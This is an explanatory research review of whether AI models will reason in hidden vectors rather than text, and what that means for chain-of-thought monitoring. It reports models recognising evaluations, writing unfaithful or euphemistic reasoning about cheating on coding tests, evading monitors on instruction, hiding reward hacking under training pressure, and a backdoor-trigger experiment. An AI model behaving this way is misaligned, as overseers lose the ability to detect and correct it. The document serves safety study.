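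Outsiders would need to be able to see those decisions. In a 2025 position paper, Pachocki and others asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers file such reports with the European Commission's AI Office.

On September 10, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) called for independently verified reports of opaque serial depth for both internal and released models, so that outsiders could learn of a new architecture before a company built a product on it. Verifiers could rely on interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers, without seeing the architecture itself. Redwood Research also suggests that companies express depth as a multiple of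 an open model's, calculated by the same method, which would give the figure a baseline that anyone could check, unlike a comparison with GPT-4.

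## Whether latent reasoning is likely to displace text

The dispute over Astra revived the older question of whether AI companies will eventually stop using written reasoning. The answer depends on what counts as "neuralese", which people use for anything from a few extra passes through a block of layers to very long chains of reasoning without words.

### A definition that can be tested

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a numerical test in two Manifold prediction markets, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* and *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*. Under this test, a system reasons mainly in text if it uses at least a million serial operations to produce its answer and every path of more than 100,000 operations passes the information through symbols that people can understand. The symbols don't have to describe the reasoning faithfully.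 Only "heavy" operations such as matrix multiplications count, so the totals are much lower than in the formula by Sheffield and colleagues.

Roger counts about 400 operations in one pass of GPT-3, so writing 10,000 tokens takes about 4 million. GPT-3 meets both conditions. An image generator with 100 layers that refines a picture 1,000 times does not meet both, because it runs about 400,000 operations with nothing readable in between. If a human neuron takes a millisecond to fire, a brain could perform 100,000 operations in sequence in 100 seconds.

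Rauno Arike's post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lowers the limit to 10,000, arguing that 100,000 would already be far beyond current models. Arike counts five heavy operations per layer, or 470 for the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B. The table applies the same count to other designs.

| Design | Layers run without a word | Heavy operations |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2, six thoughts | 84 | 420 |
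| Qwen3-235B, one pass | 94 | 470 |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 132 | 660 |
| Ouro 2.6B, four passes | 192 | 960 |
| LaTER on Qwen3-14B, 41 latent steps | 1,640 | 8,200 |
| Arike's limit | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Roger's limit | 20,000 | 100,000 |

The looped models are far below both limits. Huginn would need about 500 passes through its block to reach Arike's limit and 5,000 to reach Roger's. Astra is probably far below them too, since even if GPT-4 had 200 layers, twice its depth would be only 2,000 operations. Feeding back the hidden state adds depth much faster. A model as deep as Qwen3-235B that did this would pass Arike's limit on the 22nd step and Roger's on the 213th.

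### Arguments for a shift to vectors

The most common argument that latent reasoning will displace text is that sampling discards information. This assumes that later steps could use the information and can't get it elsewhere. Arike mentions that tokens may already capture the distinctions that matter, which is a reason to doubt that later steps could use the rest. A narrow input may even help, because the early layers can specialize in basic processing if they don't have to handle everything the top layer computed. Later steps can also get some of the discarded information from the key-value cache. The hybrid agents did nearly as well when token embeddings replaced their latent vectors, though training had kept those vectors close to words.

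Arike, paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler, still finds it strange that the best language for such machines would consist of tokens that stand for "mouth noises". This is a good reason to expect that some codes would work better than English, but those codes could also be made of discrete tokens.

Another argument is that latent reasoning is more powerful in the limit. A model that can run hidden chains of any length can still write text, so it can do everything a text model can and more. This is true almost by definition, but it supports using both media rather than giving up text. It also doesn't show that training would find the better algorithms. Arike suggested that gradient descent might learn a reasoning procedure more easily in the weights than as a series of tokens, but later called this the most handwavy argument in the post. One commenter replied that vectors may represent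 rigid logical operations poorly, in which case having to choose a token would help.

Cost per answer matters more to companies. Reasoning in vectors can lower it by taking fewer steps, but so can shorter written solutions and abstract tokens. Text also allows speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in parallel. This is harder with vectors, because a predicted vector of thousands of numbers will almost never exactly match the large model's.

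Replacing attention with a recurrent state saves memory because the state stays the same size, while the key-value cache grows with the text. Some people also expect this saving from reasoning in vectors, but Coconut and most looped language models keep attention, so they don't get it. Arike adds that a fixed state has to hold anything the model might need later, so it could be wastefully large at the start of a long task.

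Cost can also reduce the amount of written reasoning, even if models still reason in text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one reasoning briefly and is easier to monitor, but uses more compute per answer. A company that wants cheaper answers would choose the larger model, which writes less.

Finally, companies now spend a larger share of their compute after pretraining, mostly on reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its attempts one step at a time whether it reasons in text or in latents. Until recently, according to Arike, they spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later training, but xAI's Grok 4 announcement seemed to imply equal amounts. If feeding back hidden states tripled the compute needed for pretraining and halved the compute needed for later training,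 the total would rise from 101 units to 300.5 at a ratio of 100 to 1, and from 2 to 3.5 at 1 to 1. The total would stay the same only if later training with text took four times as much compute as pretraining.

A company could avoid the extra pretraining cost by adding latent reasoning after pretraining, but text would still have an advantage in later training. A text model can process all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel to update its weights, while a model that reasons through a deterministic chain of hidden states has to recompute them in order. Butt and colleagues avoided this recomputation by recording noisy soft tokens.

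### Why pretraining favors text

Suppose a model with three layers trains on the four-token text "The cat sat down". The whole text is known in advance, so an ordinary transformer can run layer 1 on all four tokens at once, then layer 2, then layer 3, and finish in three rounds. If each token also needs the top layer's output from the previous token, layer 1 can't start on "cat" until layer 3 has finished with "The". The model then needs 12 rounds, although it performs 12 layer computations in both cases.

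The difference grows with the length of the text. The next table gives the number of rounds for a 50-layer model and a 1,000-token text, excluding the backward pass that computes gradients.

| Training method | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 50 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 200 |
| 20 continuous thoughts, then the text in parallel | 1,050 |
| Hidden state fed back at every token | 50,000 |

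Looping multiplies the rounds by the number of passes, while full feedback multiplies them by the length of the text. This is a strong reason to expect companies to adopt looping long before they pretrain models with full feedback.

Full feedback wouldn't make training 1,000 times slower, because the hardware could process many texts at once instead of many positions in one text. But this works only up to the critical batch size, beyond which adding more texts to a training step barely improves the model.

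The same limit makes any deeper design slower to train. If a training step takes at least 5 seconds, a company can fit at most about 3.2 million steps into six months, which Arike gives as the usual maximum length of a training run. Doubling the depth doubles the minimum time per step and halves the number of steps that fit. The deeper model might still perform better if it learns more from each text, an advantage that would matter most to a company running out of good training data.

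Developers can also pretrain with short chains of feedback and hope that the model learns to use longer ones after fine-tuning, or limit gradients to the last few steps. Arike wrote in late 2025 that neither approach had worked at scale. Researchers have known for about 30 years that recurrent networks are hard to train, which Arike takes as evidence that there is no easy solution.

### Data, debugging and self-correction

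The internet contains a great deal of reasoning in words and none in hidden states. A model pretrained on this text learns to put its intermediate steps into words, but not how to use its own vectors as input. Teaching it to do so could take more compute than the shorter answers would save. The model also has to produce emails and code that people can use, so it has to translate any concepts that are far from human language. If its concepts are close to human language, it gains less by leaving the words out.

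This obstacle is smaller when a model learns mainly from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. Methods such as MUX also supply training targets for vectors, but they derive these targets from written solutions, so they do little to help a model learn ways of reasoning that people have never written down.

Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Arike points out that it helps users improve their prompts and developers find out why a model ignored an instruction. A commenter on the post adds that researchers can use it to see what a model is bad at and design training to fix it, and a commenter on *Reflections on Neuralese* makes a similar point. No latent method has yet shown a large performance gain over strong text models, so this convenience can still be enough reason for companies to keep text. If one does, the usual objection seems right that no company would give up such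 a gain to keep reasoning readable.

A model can also use its own text to improve. In one commenter's proposal, a model that got a wrong answer would reread its reasoning, find the mistake, insert a correction and continue from there. If the edited version led to better results, developers would train the model on it. If the model had dropped a minus sign at step 40, the correction would identify that step, whereas simple reinforcement learning makes every choice in the failed attempt less probable. A latent model would first have to learn to interpret its hidden states. Arike thinks latent models could eventually do this, but it might be much harder than reading text. The commenter reported no experiment and expected some details to be wrong.

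Evidence from human thought is weak on both sides. Albert Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no role in the mechanism of his thought, and some people report having no inner monologue. But most people think partly in words and find it useful to write things down. Arike also cites a 2015 study that found no correlation between impaired inner speech and attention or executive function, though it had only 11 patients and measured inner speech with just a silent rhyming test. Even strong evidence about people would have little bearing on the cost of training a transformer, which is the main obstacle to neuralese.

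### What the laboratories have said

OpenAI has made the most detailed public statements. In the post quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), Pachocki called strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of OpenAI's research. According to Constantin, Pachocki also warned against a race into "unmonitorability". A few days later, in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and pledged that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). The pledge is about scaling in general and sets no limit on hidden depth, so it would not stop OpenAI from adding more passes.

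Other companies are reportedly interested in similar designs. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) cites unnamed market sources who say Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed such techniques. A note from the brokerage Huatai Securities, summarized in 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026), reports that the Chinese company Zhipu has made effective depth a priority for scaling and has finished its first experiments. Both reports are secondhand, and a company may discuss a technique without ever releasing a model that uses it.

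### Forecasts

Most available forecasts come from Manifold, where people bet with play money, and Metaculus, which combines individual predictions. The figures here all predate the report about Astra and depend heavily on definitions.

In April 2026, the Manifold market *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* gave 39 percent for the start of 2027, 57 percent for 2028 and 65 percent for 2029. In a related market by the same author, *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?*, a model qualifies if it processes a latent vector with the same weights at least once more before writing a word. A model that loops twice might qualify, though it would be far from Arike's limit.

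Two other markets, both on Manifold, require that a vector can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a discrete symbol. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires only one leading model to meet this condition, while *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* requires all of them to meet it.

| By January 1 | At least one leading model (December 2025) | All leading models (October 2025) |
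|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 38% | 34% |
| 2028 | 54% | 59% |
| 2029 | 66% | 66% |
| 2030 | 87% | 83% |

At any given time, the probability that every leading model uses neuralese can't be higher than the probability that at least one does. But the markets' figure for every model is the higher one for 2028, and the two figures are equal for 2029. The 2028 inconsistency is more likely because very few people had traded than because the prices are two months apart. These markets are therefore poor evidence about whether latent reasoning will fully replace text.

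In August 2025, 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) gave a median date of June 19, 2027. By November, there were 49 forecasters and the estimate was more than five months later, at December 1, 2027. A first public release would not mean that text had been displaced, since one company could release such a model while the rest kept using text.

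Roger's question is more directly about displacement. In December 2025, Manifold traders gave a 47 percent chance that the first AI system to speed up AI progress 30-fold would reason mainly in text. The other 53 percent covers more than neuralese, because it also includes systems that need fewer than a million serial operations.

### Three possible outcomes

In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* stood at 70 percent for the end of 2030, but it would probably resolve to yes if people couldn't follow a model's thinking in any medium, including text. That would combine outcomes that have different causes and could happen separately. Schulz (2025) distinguishes neuralese from encoded reasoning, in which a model still writes tokens but people can't understand what they mean. A model can also do more work between readable tokens without exceeding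 either numerical limit.

The most likely of these outcomes is that models do more latent work between tokens, because this has already begun and doesn't require a new medium. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes Astra as much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at doing things without a chain of thought. Further gains in this ability would make this outcome more likely, especially if hidden depth grew only by small multiples. Written reasoning could still be long on the hardest problems, because users give stronger models harder tasks.

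Full replacement, with text used only for the final answer, is the least likely outcome in the next few years. It would require a solution to the training problem and a gain large enough to justify the change. The clearest sign that it was coming would be a latent model that beat a text model trained by reinforcement learning, at equal compute and over thousands of steps. The advantage would also have to hold or grow in larger models, whereas Coconut's shrank. Reports like those Redwood Research has proposed could show whether hidden depth had started to grow with the length of the reasoning. Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development, so progress could be faster than the past 30 years suggest.

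Illegible tokens would not require a new architecture. A model could keep its parallel training and random sampling while reinforcement learning gradually changed how it used words. Schulz lists three forms this could take: linguistic drift away from ordinary usage; steganography, in which ordinary-looking text hides a message; and alien reasoning, which people can't follow. Under Roger's test, long stretches of such tokens would count as opaque because people can't understand them, but Arike explicitly excludes drift from the definition of neuralese.

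Developers can test for some of these changes by paraphrasing a model's reasoning and having the model continue from the paraphrase. If accuracy falls even though the paraphrase preserves the meaning, the original wording probably carried information that a reader would miss. Another sign would be a rising share of invented or misused words during reinforcement learning, which developers could notice early enough to change the training.

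## What each medium means for monitoring

Many developers now have one language model check another's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior, which works only if there is reasoning to read. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Chains of thought are valuable evidence because they can reveal a plan before the model carries it out.

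### Why hard tasks should leave a written record

The best-known argument for relying on written reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. The argument is that a transformer's limited serial depth forces it to write down intermediate results when a task is hard enough. A harmful plan that takes that much reasoning therefore has to appear in the text, where a monitor can catch it.

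Suppose an agent has to fix a program that fails a test, and it rewrites the test instead. The edit could be an honest mistake. But if the agent writes in its chain of thought that the real bug is too hard to fix and that changing the test will hide it, the monitor can detect that the edit was deliberate.

The argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning assumes that the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning (necessity), that people or monitors can understand the text (readability), and that the text includes whatever drives the model's behavior (completeness). It also assumes that the model doesn't tailor its reasoning to whoever is reading it. Monitoring can fail if any of these assumptions is false, and different forms of latent reasoning undermine different ones.

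| Form of latent reasoning | What it mainly weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loops, filler tokens | Necessity | The model can do more work before it has to write its next meaningful word |
| Continuous thoughts | Necessity and readability | Long chains can run without words, in vectors that have no agreed meaning |
| Soft tokens | Readability, slightly | One ordinary word usually dominates each blend |
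| Abstract tokens | Readability | The model still writes out its steps, but in symbols that people can't read |
| A latent phase followed by text | Completeness | The text can omit what the model worked out in vectors |

A model's dependence on its tokens isn't enough for monitoring, because the model can depend on abstract tokens that give a monitor very little information. An ordinary text model can also violate all of these assumptions.

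Korbak and colleagues call chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

### What a monitor learns from the text

*Monitoring Monitorability* introduced a set of tests in which a second model examines what the first one did and answers a question about it. There are three kinds:

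- In intervention tests, the experimenters change the input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- In process tests, a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated to pass a coding test.

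The score is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. It is called g-mean² because this product is the square of the two rates' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that raises an alarm every time scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that were given only actions, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor. This conflicts with efficiency, because most latent and hybrid methods are meant to reduce the number of written tokens, and a shorter record usually gives a monitor less evidence.

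Investigators can also find things in text that they had not set out to measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about UK AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. If these models had reasoned in vectors, investigators would have needed to suspect such reasoning and build a detector for it.

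### How much a model can solve without writing

UK AISI estimates how much models can do without written steps by making them answer math competition problems immediately. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long a strong student would need for problems that the model gets right half the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes UK AISI's first estimate of Astra's time horizon, published in September, which was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, according to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and the best model it had tested earlier at about 6.

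The size of the jump is fairly similar in the two reports, a factor of 8.6 in September and 6.7 in December. The September baseline is Sol alone, while the December baseline is the best earlier model. It is unclear why the estimate for Astra rose from 31 to 40 minutes.

Both sets of figures estimate difficulty, so they don't mean that Astra does the equivalent of 40 minutes of human reasoning before its first word. Astra may use a shortcut that the student doesn't know. UK AISI also warned in September that its estimate might be too high because of contamination. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, in which case it could recall the answers without any hidden reasoning.

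OpenAI's tests support the direction of the change, though not its exact size. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't move its working into the answer or into tool calls. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra to users with reasoning off, but Astra also leaves its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than Sol does.

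Competition mathematics only indirectly measures what a monitor needs to catch. Planning a deception could take much less reasoning than solving a hard geometry problem, or it could require keeping track of many facts over a long task. Even so, as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, they need a written plan for fewer tasks.

Ordinary pretraining is part of the cause, since the OpenAI study by Pachocki and others linked better text prediction to better reasoning without a chain of thought. Researchers usually measure prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover has collected more evidence for the correlation between prediction and reasoning, and wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' time horizons without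 written reasoning vary with perplexity.

This is harder to avoid than a change of architecture, because a company can decide not to loop its layers, but predicting text better is the central aim of pretraining. The dispute over Astra's loop may therefore have drawn attention to the one of the two causes that is easier to control.

### Astra's measured monitorability

OpenAI ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on Astra and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor for both.

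| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test at medium effort, where it writes much less. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote long chains of similar length, which suggests that Astra's longer reasoning is often still informative.

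Chain length only partly explains why some reasoning is hard to monitor. When experimenters added a patient's opinion to the prompt in one set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared independent of the opinion, even when the chain was long. In coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, Astra's short chains tended to describe the workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this wording clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but such euphemisms are equally hard for a monitor to see through whether or not they are deliberate.

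Astra's higher score for actions only partly reflects more transparent behavior. In two tests, its final answers acknowledged more often than Sol's that the added information had influenced them. In two others, the monitor had misjudged some of Sol's runs, so the difference doesn't mean that Astra was more transparent.

Astra's reasoning shows a mild form of linguistic drift. UK AISI found it generally understandable but more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases. AISI expects that context would explain some of these phrases but not all.

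A model can be harder to monitor without being more likely to misbehave. OpenAI's alignment tests found that Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol did, and OpenAI cites this as its reason for releasing the model. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, since a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. If good behavior in tests is weaker evidence, monitoring matters more, but it has also become less reliable.

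### Control over what the text contains

OpenAI also measures chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form and content of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to mislead a reader.

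Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 percent. In a separate test by UK AISI, Astra succeeded in 93 percent of samples and Sol in 48 percent.

In one example, Astra was asked which official had been called the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and its answer was still correct. This example shows both that Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought and that it didn't need that text to recall the answer.

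Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, and named deliberate control as a future risk. Such control may have appeared sooner at Google. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the same benchmark than any model available in October. Nobody noticed when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

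OpenAI has not fully explained Astra's controllability. It is quite confident that architectural changes are not the cause, and fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure by grading chains of thought. Unlike that of earlier models, Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and this rise correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They call both controllability and performance without written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability.

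In tests by both OpenAI and UK AISI, recent models evade detection more often than earlier ones when told to, though some monitors still catch nearly every attempt.

The argument from necessity still holds for harder problems. OpenAI had Astra secretly solve mathematics problems alongside ordinary programming work, and each problem took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything always detected the mathematical reasoning. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, which limits the risk mainly to harmful acts that take little reasoning. The range of such acts grows as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

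*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI's technical report on its tests of leading models, concludes that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. This weakening did not require continuous thoughts. A comparison between text and vectors therefore has to use written reasoning as it is now, with gaps and some control by the model over its content, rather than an ideal transcript.

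### Decoding arithmetic from continuous thoughts

Continuous thoughts may also be less opaque than they appear. The model's output layer can score the vocabulary against a thought, as it does when the model writes text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used these scores to look for known solutions in the thoughts of Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. They did this only for GSM8K, because the models rarely needed their thoughts to answer logic questions.

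In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, the highest-scoring token was 30 at one thought, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. The numbers to be multiplied were among the highest-scoring tokens just before each product appeared.

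To test this on the whole dataset, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backward from the answer. For each step of a known solution, it checks whether the numbers appear among the ten highest-scoring tokens of earlier thoughts. The table shows how often it found a complete solution when the model's answer was correct.

| Model | Numbers from the thoughts only | Also allowing numbers from the question |
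|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
| Coconut on Llama, and both CODI models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

Three of the four models mostly stored results rather than the numbers used to calculate them. Allowing numbers from the question makes a match easier, but solutions taken from other problems matched only 2 to 8 percent of the time, even when the best of five was counted. The high match rates are therefore good evidence that the thoughts follow something close to the expected calculation.

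This search needs a correct solution to compare against, which a monitor normally lacks. In their other method, Dilgren and Wiegreffe assume that the top number in a thought is the result of a calculation and list the calculations that could produce it. They then change a number in the question and check whether the thought changes as predicted. If Carmen solves 6 crosswords instead of 3, a thought that holds the result of 10 × 3 should change from 30 to 60.

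On 460 problems, this method found a complete chain of verified steps for 93 percent of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when only one of three such checks had to succeed for each step, and for 67 percent when all three had to succeed. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. It was also up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2, although CODI's rate changed little with model size.

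The method thus works worst on wrong answers, where monitoring most needs it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that models may get answers wrong because they skip steps, in which case an undecodable chain could be a warning. But a decoder that fails on most errors can't explain what went wrong, and a harmful plan may succeed without any error to trigger the warning.

These models also learned their latent reasoning from written solutions to grade-school problems, and the largest has about a billion parameters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that decoding may fail for models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, where the reasoning is less closely tied to words. They cite Liang and Pan, who found that latent models encoded the intermediate results of chained tasks only when the chain had fewer than three links. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check because a single token can represent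 a number like 30, but not an intention to mislead someone.

### Detecting a planted motive

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tested whether a continuous thought model can reason toward harm while giving harmless answers. The experiment used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning in five steps. Using Coconut's curriculum, Ramjee gradually replaced these steps with continuous thoughts.

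Two added tokens, T and O, determined which reasoning and answer the model learned. The last column shows how GPT-4o classified the model's answers to 1,000 new scenarios. Its classifications matched human labels about 92 percent of the time.

| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
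| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The prompts with only T are the important case, because the answers look normal even though the model learned them together with immoral reasoning. To detect this state, Ramjee trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute

p = σ(w · z + b).

Here z is a continuous thought, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The probes learned to distinguish prompts with T and O from prompts with only O. Ramjee then tested whether they could distinguish prompts with only T from prompts with neither. The answers to these two kinds of prompt are nearly the same, and guessing would be right half the time.

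| Thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 89.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 71.2% | 64.8% | 58.3% |

Ramjee interprets the decline as the model planning early and suppressing the plan later, and recommends that monitors focus on early thoughts. A simpler explanation is that the probe could succeed by detecting traces of T, since only one side of both the training and test comparisons includes that token. Those traces might also fade from one thought to the next. A useful control would be another token that was equally frequent in training but had no effect on the reasoning.

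The experiment also doesn't show how much the thoughts contribute to the answer. The model can still attend to the prompt when it answers, so it could learn to answer immorally whenever both T and O are present. Removing the thoughts, as Aswal and colleagues did, would help test this. The result therefore shows that a probe can detect a planted condition when the answer doesn't reveal it, but is weak evidence that the probe detects harmful reasoning.

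Even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms if misbehavior is rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and the probe is right 89.4 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 89 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,600 others, so only about one alarm in 120 would be real. As Ramjee acknowledges, it is also unclear whether the method works in larger models, in other latent designs or when nobody planted the misbehavior.

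Probes on internal activations work with text models too, and OpenAI is investigating them as a supplement to reading chains of thought. Their main limitation is that someone has to decide what to look for and supply examples of it, whereas a reader of the text can notice a problem nobody anticipated.

### Whether text was ever a safeguard

Critics of chain-of-thought monitoring argue that text was never a sound safeguard, so losing it would matter less than its defenders think. Research that Ramjee reviews supports the premise, finding that models can write plausible reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached an answer, leave out information that influenced them, and justify a conclusion afterward. Astra's independent-sounding reasons in the health questions are a recent example. The experiments with filler tokens also show that visible text can be unrelated to the computation behind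 it.

A clean chain of thought doesn't prove good behavior, because misbehavior may not show in the text. Suppose 10 runs in 100 involve misbehavior, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If misbehavior shows in the text 80 percent of the time, 2 of the 92 clean-looking runs are bad, or 2.2 percent. If it shows only 20 percent of the time, 8 of the 98 clean-looking runs are bad, or 8.2 percent, which is only slightly below the 10 percent rate among all runs.

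The objection is much weaker against using text to detect problems. In both cases, every alarm in the example is real, and the monitor catches misbehavior that would otherwise go unnoticed. Actions alone are often too ambiguous. In OpenAI's example, a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research can look the same as a model that isn't good enough. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitoring reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone, which is further evidence that the text has practical value even though it is unreliable.

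The disagreement therefore depends partly on what developers use the text for. A developer that cites clean reasoning as evidence that a model is safe should take the objection seriously whatever the medium. But a developer that uses text to find and investigate incidents would find this harder with vectors, since the available decoders have recovered only simple arithmetic.

### Training for legibility

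Another response is that developers could train models to be easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C),

where C is the chain of thought, O the output, and H the uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests and complies with the rest, so that its choice carries 1 bit. If reading the reasoning always reveals the choice, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reader can predict it correctly 90 percent of the time for either choice, it is about 0.53 bits, and if the reasoning gives no clue, it is 0.

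Bakker and Anwar first tested the method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. The method made all three easier to monitor. In models that had not been altered this way, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors and probes to predict, and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

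The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. That matters because direct pressure on the reasoning can backfire. Cheng quotes the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put such pressure on chains of thought. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) rose by 26 percent, while words associated with it became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

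Mutual information avoids this pressure, but it doesn't guarantee complete reasoning. A model that chooses option C because of a hint can write that C is correct and give a plausible reason without mentioning the hint. Its reasoning then predicts the output perfectly but omits the cause. Intervention tests, which check whether a monitor can detect a hint's influence, would directly measure how often this happens after training.

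The method also depends on the model already reasoning in human language. Replacing each word with its own arbitrary symbol leaves the mutual information unchanged. If a model reasons in abstract tokens or vectors, the same reward could therefore make its reasoning more informative about the answer without making any of it readable to people.
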